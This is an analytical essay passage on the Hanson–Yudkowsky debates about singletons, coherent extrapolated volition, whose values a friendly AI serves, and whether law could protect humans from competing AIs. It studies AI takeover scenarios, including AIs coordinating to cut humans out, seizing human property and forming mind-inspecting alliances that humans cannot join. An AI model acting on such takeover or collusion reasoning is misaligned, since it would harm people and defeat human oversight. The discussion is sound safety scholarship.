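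The difficulty of knowing what people are doing with their computers favors neither man. A singleton would also have to look inside every computer, or control what people could build, to be sure nobody was running a private torture chamber. Yudkowsky's example is an argument for universal inspection, but a central power that went bad might use inspection on that scale to stay in place forever, a danger Bostrom had pointed out.

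Shulman asked who would use their resources on policing. If punishing a torturer takes resources from the neighbors and brings them no benefit, colonists who have survived a long race for resources will not do it. Even a small loss adds up. Suppose colonists who help police others start out equal in number to those who leave it to somebody else, but grow 1 percent less per generation. They will fall to about 45 percent of the population after 20 generations and all but vanish after 2,000.

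Russell answered that the neighbors might recover the resources they used for punishment by seizing some of the offender's property. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's assumption that conquering a developed colony uses more resources than it yields. The neighbors could destroy the torturer's star system, but they would gain nothing and would also kill the captives. A threat might work without a fight if the torturer believed it and handed over what they demanded, but he would have less reason to believe it if he knew that carrying it out would leave every neighbor worse off.

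Shulman also pointed out that Bostrom's examples of a singleton included a shared moral code that everybody spreads and defends, so a hundred neighbors who reliably enforced such a code might already be one. Russell said that by a definition that broad, humanity was living in a singleton now, and that nobody would object to keeping it. That seems hasty, since Bostrom required a singleton to be able to coordinate the whole world, and no moral code in 2008 was strong enough to do that. Still, Russell and Yudkowsky were closer on this question than they sounded, because both wanted a rule against torture that held everywhere. They disagreed about whether separate powers would go on enforcing it.

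### Whether building the AI is an act of war

Hanson repeated his charge in the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*. He wrote that if a person announces that he is building an AI and plans for it to take over the world, that sounds like a declaration of total war on everybody else. He allowed that the builder might recruit as large a coalition as possible and design the AI not to favor the coalition's members. The builder might also reasonably feel forced to act because rivals would otherwise take over.

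Yudkowsky rejected almost every part of Hanson's definition of total war. He did not think the world was bent on defeating him, and he cooperated with it whenever he shopped at a supermarket. He said that his project had not yet stabbed anyone in the throat. He liked both dissent and luxury, and would refuse only to surrender.

Yudkowsky also compared Hanson to a libertarian who overhears some socialist friends talking and is shocked that they want babies to starve. The socialists have not mentioned babies. The libertarian has inferred the starvation from a theory of what socialism leads to, which the socialists do not share. In the same way, Yudkowsky said, he had talked about large local jumps in ability and Hanson had inferred the war. On this account, they disagreed mainly about consequences, which is plausible, since Hanson said he too feared conflict.

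Hanson replied that a person who steps on an ant may hardly be trying, but an ant that understood what was happening might well call it total war. A person who announces that he means to squash the ant, and badly underestimates what it can do in return, may get hurt. Similarly, if AIs cannot in fact take over easily, projects that say they plan to take over could still start a serious and harmful conflict.

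Yudkowsky's examples of shopping at supermarkets and not stabbing people in the throat do not answer that argument, because the danger comes from what other people conclude about the plan. That danger exists under either man's forecast, although whether the project is worth the risk depends on the forecast. Yudkowsky judged the charge by how the builder treated other people, while Hanson was thinking of those who would find themselves living under the new AI without having been asked.

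## December 2008: whose values a friendly AI would serve

Five days after Yudkowsky defended singletons, Hanson tried to find out which danger worried Yudkowsky most. In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, posted on 5 December, he split the idea of a friendly AI in two. Project friendliness is about how the people who win the race treat those who lose. Product friendliness is about whether the new AIs or ems cooperate with their makers or rebel against them.

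Hanson thought people could usually manage the race between AI projects. Rival projects could merge, share information or buy shares in one another. He had in mind Imperial, a board game about the First World War in which the players are bankers. A banker whose country is under threat can fight or buy control of the attacker. Hanson also thought that an AI's makers had good reasons of their own to prevent it from rebelling. He allowed that regulation might be justified, since a very destructive AI would hurt many people outside the project that built it.

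Yudkowsky chose product friendliness "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". Hanson then added that the main trouble would come from the most biased project leaders. If all the projects took the danger seriously, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and go slowly enough to keep track. He suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, might produce a consensus that the leaders would believe.

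Yudkowsky didn't think caution would be enough. He argued that an AI's makers could learn little from its good behavior in a test about what it would do in very different circumstances, and that a single missing or distorted value could make the difference between utopia and dystopia. He called the problem "a challenge of pure technical knowledge stripped of all social aspects", and admitted that he did not know how to solve it. Hanson asked why he didn't concentrate on convincing other people that it was so hard. He suggested that they would then hold off until somebody had a solution, and that while arguing they might convince Yudkowsky that he was wrong.

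Yudkowsky's priority makes sense for someone who expects nearly every project to destroy the world by mistake, since how the winners treat the losers matters only if people survive. But a project that succeeds becomes more dangerous to its rivals, because an AI that reliably does what its makers intend gives them all the power it has. Four days later, Hanson wrote as if Yudkowsky had no answer to this, though Yudkowsky had published one in 2004.

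### Two accounts of where values come from

In *Two Visions of Heritage*, posted on 9 December, Hanson described what he thought the present would pass on to the future. People have inherited a huge stock of innovations, built into living cells, human minds and the habits of hunting, farming and industry. Competition produced most of these innovations, and they carry values as well as beliefs. When a newer layer of this stock grows faster, people rely on it more, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Ems would do without biological bodies but keep human minds and industrial habits. Values would go on changing as the stock grew, and at best each generation would mostly avoid disasters and add a little.

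Hanson retold Yudkowsky's scenario in biblical terms. In his telling, a small team of geniuses, probably already alive, builds an AI that takes over the world and reinvents everything from raw data. It can erase the older heritage more thoroughly than the biblical flood. From then on the universe has "a God to rule us all", which forever loves whatever its makers told it to love. Hanson thought the makers would probably tell it to love themselves, their descendants, their associates and their values.

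Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly", and asked whether there was any change in values that Hanson, in his own vision of the future, would regard as a disaster. He argued that if hardly anyone in the future shared a person's values, that future would probably contain little that the person cared about. He asked what good Hanson expected the future to contain even if almost nobody there valued it for its own sake. If the answer was "nothing", he argued, people should take almost any risk to prevent that future.

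Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a change in values that didn't seem terrible to him, he returned to an idea from his 1994 essay, that ems might be only mildly upset at death if other recent copies lived on.

This does not answer the question. Hanson named a change he could tolerate, but he did not name a good that would survive without anyone valuing it, or a change he would refuse. He could have challenged the premise instead. By his account, future minds inherit most of their ancestors' defining traits, and ems would start as copies of particular people, so they would share many human values. That defense works well for the first generations but gets weaker the longer selection runs, as his own hardscrapple colonists show.

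Hanson's calm about the ems is some evidence of his temperament, because another person could accept the whole forecast and be appalled.

### What coherent extrapolated volition would work out

Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's answer to what a Friendly AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he mistakenly thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he asked for box A.

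The AI would model each living person's mind in as much detail as it needed and estimate what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the person they wished to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The estimate would also assume that people had "grown up farther together", so the AI would predict how they would influence one another over time rather than what each would conclude alone.

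Yudkowsky said three things make such a prediction less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when he would complain whether or not he got the banana. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the predicted wish to the present Fred. If the distance is short, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, but if it is long, he would find his own improved wishes incomprehensible.

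The AI would then act where people's predicted wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. It would also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's remote future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely for reasons nobody today can grasp, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. The AI would leave options open where the future depended on choices people had not yet made.

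Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days and left the correction in the paper. He now saw the procedure as a way to find out what people would want in its place, which might be another AI, a legislature, a constitution or something nobody had thought of. Requiring wide agreement for every change could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, so he moved the rules about agreement from the required design to a list of features that people might want later.

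Hanson's God, which never wavers in loving what its makers told it to love, does not match the published plan well. The plan's central procedure could even result in a vote to abolish it. Yudkowsky also expected people's values to change, perhaps in ways that would horrify everyone alive. He compared this to showing the America of 2000 to somebody from 1800. He differed from Hanson in wanting learning and reflection to drive the change. In Hanson's account, competition drives much of it.

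### Why the programmers could not write in their own ideals

Yudkowsky ruled out giving the AI a list of moral principles, however good they sounded. If human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the programmers copy ten of them, the AI will ignore the rest. It might take away people's liberty to keep them safe, because nobody had put liberty on the list. The programmers might also be wrong about the ten, and future generations would have to live with the mistake.

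Yudkowsky tested the rule on people he regarded as enemies. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and afraid that some error of their own would ruin the future of Islam. To find advice that would save people from errors they cannot see, the programmers ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew with the same job. He would ignore them if they told him to follow the Qur'an, but they might tell him to distrust his present opinions, ask what he would think if he knew more, and include everybody else in the calculation. Yudkowsky tried to follow the advice he would give the terrorists, which meant that his own politics had no more place in the AI than theirs.

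He hoped the rule would also give people less to fight over. Programmers with opposite politics might all accept it, each expecting it to prove them right.

The paper proposed several safeguards:

- If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would not guess. It would leave the problem and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.
- A "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.
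- The programmers could switch the AI off before its final launch but could not steer it.
- If the first definition of volition failed, they could try others, up to about three in all. A choice among three gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future.

Yudkowsky was unsure about the Last Judge, because even a tolerant person from 1800 might have vetoed the world of 2000, and a judge who rejected every strange result would defeat the purpose of asking.

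If the makers kept to the plan, the ban on private ideals would stop them from telling the AI to favor themselves and their friends, as Hanson suggested they would. But they would still decide whether to create such an AI, how to define "volition" and when to start. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2004, when he wrote that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

### The pie and the act of war

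On 11 December Yudkowsky answered *Two Visions of Heritage* with *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions without the arguments for them. He repeated that programmers must not give an AI "libertarianism or socialism or making people happy or whatever". He wanted the AI to combine the views that all humans might reach on reflection and look for what has the most coherent support among them. He thought Hanson had been unfair in November to call this a declaration of total war. He suggested that Hanson might have a very different idea of what people would want on reflection, or might expect the project to fail and produce a paternalistic God, but thought it more likely that Hanson had not read all the posts.

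Hanson replied that people can express their loves at many levels of abstraction. A man can love Suzy, or kind and funny women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects. The last is very abstract, but it is still his love. Similarly, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that loved the choices of a process that took many people's wants into account. Hanson granted that this might well be a superior love, but he said it was still Yudkowsky's, and that many of the people who would live under such an AI would see the attempt to build it as "an act of war against them".

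Yudkowsky objected to the word "love" because it suggested a direct taste, like his liking for cookies. He had no such taste for seeing everyone's considered wishes carried out, and adopted that aim in an attempt to be fair. He wrote that someone who voluntarily cuts a pie into three shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it, even though cutting it fairly shows that the person values fairness. He argued that, by Hanson's reasoning, George Washington was a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

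The pie came from a dialogue in which three people find one in a forest and cannot agree on how to share it. In *The Bedrock of Fairness*, Yudkowsky (2008) told a commenter that he was addressing people who respond to his work by asking "Friendly to who?" or by saying that he must be the one who gets to define "friendly."

Yudkowsky has the better argument about the content of the values. A fair division and a seizure both express somebody's values, but they treat other people very differently. Hanson observed that an abstract value is still a value, but this is true of any rule, including the property rights he relied on to keep the peace among ems. If it counted against a fair AI, it would count against property rights too.

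The pie helps Yudkowsky much less on the separate question of who has the authority to install the values. All three people in the forest are present and can argue, and none of them owned the pie before. One reader of the dialogue remarked that whoever baked it probably had a better claim than any of them. The world is more like a pie that people have already divided, very unequally, and begun to eat. Even if someone gathered up all the slices and recut them with perfect fairness, the people at the table could still ask who gave him the authority to do it. Yudkowsky's examples of Washington and Martin Luther King don't help here either, since Washington gave up power that others had granted him, and King had to persuade the country and never had power over it.

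Yudkowsky can reply that if the first superintelligence will control the world whatever anyone does, nobody can preserve the status quo, and a builder who plans to share the world fairly is better than one who plans to keep it. This argument is strong only if his forecast is right. A few days later, Yudkowsky set the forecast aside and asked Hanson to imagine already having unlimited power.

Hanson's remark about war, like his warning in November, concerns how people would react, and people can mistake a fair offer for an attack. To show that the project wrongs them, Hanson also needed to claim that nobody may put others under a new supreme power without asking them first, which he came close to saying but never did.

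### Consent that nobody has given

Coherent extrapolated volition relies on what people would agree to, but Yudkowsky thought humans should not use that standard with one another. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to serve Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky wrote that people are bad at judging what others would want and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good.

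Yudkowsky made an exception for the AI because an obedient one could do serious harm. He thought that giving Fred a genie that would grant a fatal wish, after Fred had brushed aside a warning, was hardly better than shooting him. That is a good reason for the AI to refuse some wishes, but a weaker one for it to remake the world in Fred's name while Fred objects. The rule that the AI needs more agreement to act than to prevent something would have respected that difference, but it was among the rules Yudkowsky removed from the required design.

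Christian Rovner, whose questions appear in the 2004 paper, raised the libertarian objection that the procedure could coerce individuals. He noted that Yudkowsky had admitted that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. Yudkowsky agreed that the danger was real. But he replied that an AI can learn that a right is inalienable only from people who think so, and that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would be taking over the world. He said that if he tried to list ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

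He also argued that a collective process can still result in every individual being left alone, but if the programmers begin by giving each individual a separate domain, nobody can later revise the rules for how the domains interact. He would therefore start with the collective process, though he admitted that he would be wrong to do so if libertarianism is correct.

That argument depends on a collective process remaining willing to give up its power once in charge, and Rovner feared that it might not. He worried more that a central process would enforce a mistake, while Yudkowsky worried more about a mistake that no central process could repair. Neither man's forecast about the speed of AI affects this disagreement, so it is one of the places where a difference in political temperament is easiest to see, although Yudkowsky called his own position moral caution.

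*Position* (2026), a paper about what AI should aim at, also objects that the proposal rests entirely on what people would want. An AI that concluded that idealized humanity would approve of a kindly deception would deceive. The paper prefers to require accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules, which even idealized wishes could not override, and to leave room for many values beyond these. Yudkowsky's reply to Rovner applies here too, because somebody has to choose the requirements. *Position* answers that almost any goal depends on them as means, so they impose much less than a list of ends would. That seems right about accuracy and competence. But the paper grants that people's idealized wishes might not include honesty, and in that case the designers would overrule those wishes on their own authority.

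The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had raised the politics of the plan much earlier, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He thought the plan improved on the institute's previous guidelines, which had relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but he complained that it discounted politics before the singularity (the arrival of superintelligence). Yudkowsky had indeed tried to keep politics out. In his 2004 paper, he charged members of a mailing list $10 for 48 hours of arguing about what the AI would decide, because he feared that such arguments would crowd out technical work. Pointing out flaws was free. Even so, if many people would regard the project as an act of war, its developers should hear from them in the years before launch.

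### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky returned to these problems on Arbital, a website he helped start to explain difficult subjects. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the calculation to people now alive. It leaves other mammals to human judgment, arguing that if people would come to care about animals after enough thought, the AI would discover this and protect them. Including animals from the start might make a mistake permanent.

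The same reasoning would allow the project's contributors to consult only themselves. If it is right to include everybody, their own improved wishes would presumably lead to that. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty, and his answer was partly political. Living people, unlike animals and the dead, can protest, withdraw their support or get angry at a project that ignores them. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an obvious choice that people can settle on without bargaining. Young children and isolated tribes are no threat to the project either, but he included them because he thought ignoring them would be acting like a jerk.

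A commenter on the page doubted that giving all living people equal weight was the obvious choice. One person might want to count everyone who has ever lived, another might want to include every creature whose wishes could be extrapolated, and a rich person might want to weight people by their present influence. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the power of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The reply pointed to two new sections, one on why to include everyone and one on what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem.

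In that problem, 90 percent of humanity would, even after every improvement, happily create artificial people and hurt them. As a check, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI first work out everyone's extrapolated volition, then let the contributors' extrapolated volition, weighted by how much each had contributed, accept or reject the result. After a rejection, the AI would calculate again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated volition rejected that result too, the AI would shut down.

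Yudkowsky defended the veto by saying that people's own power may not be used against them, so builders who would regret running a machine need not run it. This is a persuasive case for switching the machine off. But the recalculation goes further, because the contributors' vote can then determine whose wishes the AI discards. The contributors could not dictate the outcome, but they would have to approve it. Hanson's charge that the plan puts a few people above everyone else applies more strongly to this version than to the one he was criticizing in 2008.

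The method of combining wishes can also give great power to a few people by accident. The page suggests a model of Bostrom's in which parties representing different views bargain as in a parliament and use their influence on what matters most to them. A small group that cares intensely about animals could then prevent cruelty to them. But the outcome depends on what happens if the talks fail, and in Bostrom's original version a randomly chosen party then becomes dictator.

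Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rewards spite. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and any other dictator would create heaven. With heaven worth 1 and nothing at all worth 0, the lottery is worth this much to an ordinary person:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Ordinary people would do better to accept nothing than to risk what the rule for failed negotiations might bring. The 1 percent could therefore demand the whole future in return for not creating hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem and wrote that anyone who could not reliably see it, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

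By then he no longer recommended coherent extrapolated volition for the first powerful AI. Arbital's advice is to first build an AI for some limited task, to get past the immediate danger, and save coherent extrapolated volition for a later AI. That makes the design problem easier, but the people who build and use the first AI would act before anyone had consulted humanity's extrapolated wishes.

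### When wishes do not agree

In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped that people's wishes would agree more than their quarrels suggest. He wrote that the mutual hatred of Israelis and Palestinians cancels out, while Gandhi and King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Some disagreements also rest on errors of fact or on impulses people would rather not have. If the improved wishes still had nothing in common, he was willing to conclude that humanity did not want anything in the relevant sense, and he forbade the AI to force an answer.

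*Personal Universes* (2019) is more pessimistic. Citing work in moral philosophy and on voting, it argues that people's moral preferences probably can't be merged without sacrificing somebody's interests, and it proposes a separate universe for each person. Yudkowsky had considered something similar in 2004 and worried that a six-month-old's own wishes might not include growing up. Private universes also raise the problem of a torturer with a computer full of captives, an example he had used in November 2008 to argue for rules that hold everywhere.

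His better reply is that the AI doesn't need to merge people's values on every question. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want a paperclip-making AI to eat them, but disagree about pizza toppings. A Friendly AI should protect them from the paperclip-maker and let them choose their own toppings. This avoids the impossibility argument by giving the AI much less to do, and people who disagree would still decide most things themselves.

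Some later writers prefer not to start from a wish common to all humanity. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects as unhelpful the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover and achieve. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and it plans for a messy collection of actors with many different aims. Both are closer to Hanson's picture of how values develop, though neither shows that people would fail to agree on a few basic protections.

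If the AI found no agreement even about the paperclip-maker, Arbital advises rethinking the definition of volition. That is sensible when the wish is so widely shared, but the designers would have to judge at that stage which results are too odd to believe.

Paul Gowder had pressed a similar point in the comments on *The Bedrock of Fairness*, arguing from political philosophy. Yudkowsky had suggested that people might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they heard the arguments. Gowder answered that if no order is uniquely correct, the choice among them is political and comes before anything a superintelligence can do. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be enough if 98 percent of people, in nearly every predicted future, chose the same order and called it the right one. Gowder would instead go by what the society that built the machine accepted at the time. Both would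 let agreement decide, but Gowder wanted the agreement of actual people, while Yudkowsky would have used a prediction of what better-informed people would say.

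## December 2008 and after: whether law could protect humans among competing AIs

Hanson had less need to settle whose values a friendly AI should serve, because he thought people could live safely beside machines that did not share their values. His alternative to one benevolent AI was many AIs and ems living under the same laws as humans. Whether those laws would still protect people once machines held most of the power is largely a factual question. Even someone who generally prefers many competing powers to one would have little reason to want them here if the competitors would wipe people out.

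### Whether selfish agents can keep the peace

*Wrapping Up* (Hanson, 2008), posted on 7 December, began with how people cooperate now. Personal bonds hold small groups together but do little among millions of strangers. Hanson thought strangers cooperate because they dislike risk, mostly want resources that fighting would destroy, and are clever enough to maintain property rights and enforce deals. He raised his own children because they shared his values, but taught other people's children for pay.

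He wanted to treat AI developers much like owners of dangerous dogs. Someone who keeps a pit bull should be able to pay if it hurts the neighbors, and an AI developer should have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that it could pay for any plausible harm. Insurers who feared a large claim would test the AI and slow the project down where necessary. This could work well for ordinary accidents, but an insurer has little reason to charge for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to make a claim.

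Yudkowsky replied that people keep their agreements partly because evolution gave them a sense of honor and group loyalty. If people were truly selfish, he thought, the economy would collapse or require vastly more spending on policing. He pointed to failed states where the police stop buses to collect bribes. He said truly selfish police would shoot the passengers and rob the bodies unless they expected to collect more bribes from them later.

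He also thought Hanson had left out a weak point. It is much easier to argue that AIs will not pull far ahead of one another than that AIs as a group will not pull far ahead of humans. To such AIs, people would be as slow as statues, unable to defend themselves and of no economic use. If the AIs did not care about people, cutting humans out of the system would be a "trivial coordination problem." This objection does not require a foom, because people could lose everything to an economy of AIs without any single AI taking over.

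Hanson answered that most economists would disagree. He argued that selfish people would need more policing in small groups, where loyalty now helps, but that large-scale cooperation already depends on institutions. AIs would need institutions too, and would not want to endanger the ones that kept the peace among them. He thought it would be far from easy to exterminate humans and keep those institutions intact. He also asked why an AI that nobody had designed to be friendly should turn out to be purely selfish.

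Two days later, in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson defended the way economists model such agents. Critics usually complain that economic models leave out too much human nature, so he found it odd that Yudkowsky thought the agents in them were too human. A simple model assumes agents who are selfish, know everything, make no mistakes and perfectly enforce every deal. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists can't tell whether these agents are people or AIs. He added that economists drop such assumptions when they have reason to. They would have to drop the assumption of perfect enforcement here, because the dispute is about whether anyone would enforce deals with humans.

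Hanson seems to have the better case on what causes large-scale cooperation. Yudkowsky's own example supports him, since the police in a failed state presumably inherited the same sense of honor as police elsewhere but lack working institutions. But institutions can keep the peace among their members without protecting outsiders. Hanson had also noted that AIs might open their minds to inspection to prove they meant to keep a promise. Yudkowsky saw this as a danger, because an AI that could watch all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code would find it much easier than a person to join a trustworthy alliance, and humans could not join on the same terms.

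### A country to retire in

Hanson returned to the subject in *Prefer Law to Values* the week after the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He had asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want, and most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easily killed. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges. At a workshop after the summit, two dozen experts were more willing to accept powerful robots, but most thought it very important that robots have the right values. Hanson thought law was more important.

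Hanson asked readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. Few would look for a place where everyone was short and sickly, or decide by how its people had answered a survey about their values. They would want friends nearby, good work, low prices and little fear of violence or theft. A retiree would worry less about work but would still want safe property. Hanson thought robots would at first resemble capable immigrants, but once they were vastly more capable than people, humanity would be like someone retiring abroad. As long as the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned, though they would no longer be at the center of things.

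The comparison makes a good case for caring about how powerful neighbors behave as well as what they value, but it gives less reason to expect them to behave well. A retiree can find out how a country has treated foreign owners before moving there, and can leave if the government starts taking their houses. A society of competing AIs does not exist yet, so humans cannot check its record, and they might never be able to leave it.

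Many commenters thought the robots would exterminate people. Hanson replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), where he applied his 1994 argument about why short people do not kill tall people to retirees. Workers could kill all the retirees today and no longer support them, but the killing would be hard to organize, and everyone who took part would fear being next. Retirees would also hear of the plan early, retaliate against the planners and suggest other victims.

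The 1994 essay had also warned that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so it recommended integrating uploads into ordinary society. One reader objected that attempts to exterminate whole groups had been far from rare over the previous two centuries, though he had read that they now killed a smaller share of the population. Both men could be right if integration protects people, since many of the victims belonged to groups that their neighbors had come to see as separate.

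### Hanson's reasons for fearing robots

In April 2010 Hanson discussed a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected disaster if a powerful AI had the wrong values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson called this "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values" and considered three reasons people might fear robots with different values.

Hanson thought one reason robots seem threatening is an inherited fear of strangers. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, who looked, talked and acted as they did, so it was probably safest to kill an unexpected stranger on sight. People have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties. These require each side to know what behavior to expect and to speak a language the other can translate, but they do not require shared values. Hanson concluded that the inherited fear is not a good reason to be afraid of robots.

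People might also fear that richer neighbors will outbid them. When cars replaced horses, people best suited to working with horses could expect lower relative wages. The horses did far worse, because most could not earn enough to pay for their keep. Hanson observed that most of what people want depends on how much they have, regardless of what others have, but that land with a view of the sea is limited. Different values can reduce competition for it, since robots that prefer mountains will leave more of the coast to people. Anyone afraid that their descendants would not survive could save. Interest rates had long been high and wages were far above subsistence, so he thought modest savings could support many descendants if property remained secure.

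The horses had no savings and no right to own any, so the example shows how much Hanson's advice depends on property rights. His point about sea views also holds only if robots and people want different things, because an AI that can turn any matter and energy into more paperclips would use the mountains and the coast too.

Hanson took war and theft more seriously. He acknowledged that both still happen and that nobody can guarantee they will keep declining, but he thought nations had greatly reduced them through commitments and mutual monitoring, with little help from sympathy for distant foreigners. He argued that people seem to gain a good deal on balance when foreigners grow rich, even though they often fear that a rich China or India would try to conquer the world. He thought the mere possibility of future theft hardly justified genocide now, so he wanted people to work on better large-scale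 cooperation.

Hanson recommended treating robots like foreigners, cautiously but expecting gains from trade, until someone gave a particular reason to fear robots more. Yudkowsky had already given him such a reason in 2008. Other countries would lose a great deal by attacking China or India, which have workers, customers and armies, but the people Yudkowsky described would have nothing to sell and no way to fight back.

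Hanson added a clarification on 6 April because readers seemed to have missed his point. He thought worrying about the overall difference between human and robot values distracted people from more useful work, though he did not deny that robots were dangerous or that their values mattered. He gave much the same advice as in 1994, that humans and robots should live intermingled and share institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible.

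### When law protects the weak

The researcher Katja Grace agreed with only part of this. Two people can share a value without helping each other, for example if each wants comfort only for himself. But an AI that wanted *other people* to be comfortable would have reason to help them. Grace thought good values would in principle be worth far more than trade, and she compared the difference to that between trading with the world economy and having the world economy want above all to please you.

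Grace still expected law to get more attention, and thought it should, because people can't easily tell what a cleverer mind values. Companies already present this problem. Someone who asks a company for cheap red paint may later find that it has polluted the river. It is hard to learn whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and nearly impossible to learn whether its decisions about those breaks are the best ones by some agreed set of values. People therefore regulate companies with rules they can check. Most people would also have to trust the skill and good intentions of whoever built any given AI.

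She made an exception for an AI so powerful that only its programmer has any say, where values may matter most. On her account, whether to rely on law or values depends heavily on the takeoff forecast, so Hanson and Yudkowsky could have accepted everything she said and still disagreed.

Grace had originally doubted that law could restrain AIs far more powerful than people, but she partly changed her mind after asking how law restrains anyone. Law stops the strongest coalition from taking what it wants because the members of a very large group commit in advance to defend anyone whom others try to dominate. An AI that wanted to rob humans would have to recruit a majority in secret, and everyone it approached would have reason to report it. If the plot succeeded, its members would belong to a smaller group in which looting had already succeeded once, so any of them might be robbed next.

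None of that requires AIs to be kind. Grace was less sure how much human law depends on kindness. Most people would refuse to rob a helpless minority even if they could do so without consequences, so the safety of old people is poor evidence for the power of law. Grace thought it would be more informative to look at people whom others would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She suspected that law usually leaves these groups much better off, but had not studied the question in depth.

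Her argument gives people reason to expect protection under four conditions:

- No AI, and no small group of AIs that can easily agree, has more power than everyone else combined.
- Conspirators can't recruit a majority without somebody exposing them.
- AIs that rob humans have to worry that other AIs will later do the same to them.
- There is no obvious line between humans and everybody else at which the law could stop.

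The law can protect people who are not powerful, provided enough powerful agents uphold it. But Grace thought a clear dividing line between humans and AIs would be dangerous. If every AI expects the others to side against humans, they can coordinate without plotting in secret. They may also see robbing humans as a special case that threatens none of them. She therefore hoped for many kinds of robots and mixtures of human and robot, and thought it would be terrible to give humans and robots separate laws from the start.

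Hanson had already explained in *Wrapping Up* why he doubted that one AI would become stronger than everyone else. He thought AIs improved mainly by accumulating small pieces of content that many developers could share, and much less through new designs. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness, for a total gain of 2²⁰ or about a million times, would be nowhere near enough in his view. This was a forecast about how AI would develop, so evidence about courts or property could not confirm it.

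### Owners who produce nothing

Hanson's plan faces a harder test if people can no longer do any useful work but still own land, houses and shares. Retirees show that a group can live on its savings for decades without others killing its members. But most workers have parents and hope to grow old themselves, while an AI will never become an old human. Heirs who live on investments are a slightly better comparison, because most workers will never join them. Even so, these heirs can vote and hire lawyers, and many people would consider it wrong to kill them.

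How much the group owns also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 AIs own one unit of wealth each and all humans together own 10. If the AIs seize everything that humans own and divide it equally, each AI becomes 1 percent richer. Seizure pays on average only if

(1 − p)(1 + s) > 1,

where s is the proportional gain and p is the added chance that the AI will later lose everything because robbery has become normal. With s at 0.01, an added risk of just 1 percent is enough to make the robbery a bad bet, even if it costs nothing to carry out. If humans own 1,000 units instead, the AIs double their wealth by taking them, and the added risk has to reach 50 percent before they do better to obey the law.

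Hanson accepted something close to this in *Two Visions of Heritage*. He wrote that nobody would enforce a system that let a few companies own every word and charge for its use. He also did not expect future people to enforce rights that gave most of the world's income to a few unproductive "ancients" left over from earlier times. But he thought they would probably enforce limited rights to things like land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves, and that even a tiny fraction of the world's enormous wealth would be plenty for the ancients to live on.

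That makes the early years look more dangerous than the later ones. Humans own almost everything at first. If the economy grows quickly and AIs own most of what they add, the human share may become too small to be worth stealing. If AIs can seize property before then, they will have much more to gain.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an extreme version of legal protection. It describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require humans to obey the mice. The mice make decisions by running across a board marked with the options. The humans would surely take control, though nobody can say how or when. The example is a strong objection to a plan in which people keep almost everything, but a weaker one to Hanson's hope that they might keep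 a little.

The supplement also rejects the idea that AIs would fear the precedent set by seizing human property. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't make his neighbors think he will rob them, and AIs might see taking property from humans in much the same way. They might also inspect one another's minds, or together build a new AI they all trusted to represent them. Humans probably couldn't take part in such a deal, because they would be too easy to cheat.

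Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argued that comparisons with animals can mislead. Ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes, if anyone could explain the job to them. People can talk to AIs, so AIs might trade with people even if people were much less capable. This is a good reason to expect trade as long as people have something to offer, but not when their only asset is land that an AI could take.

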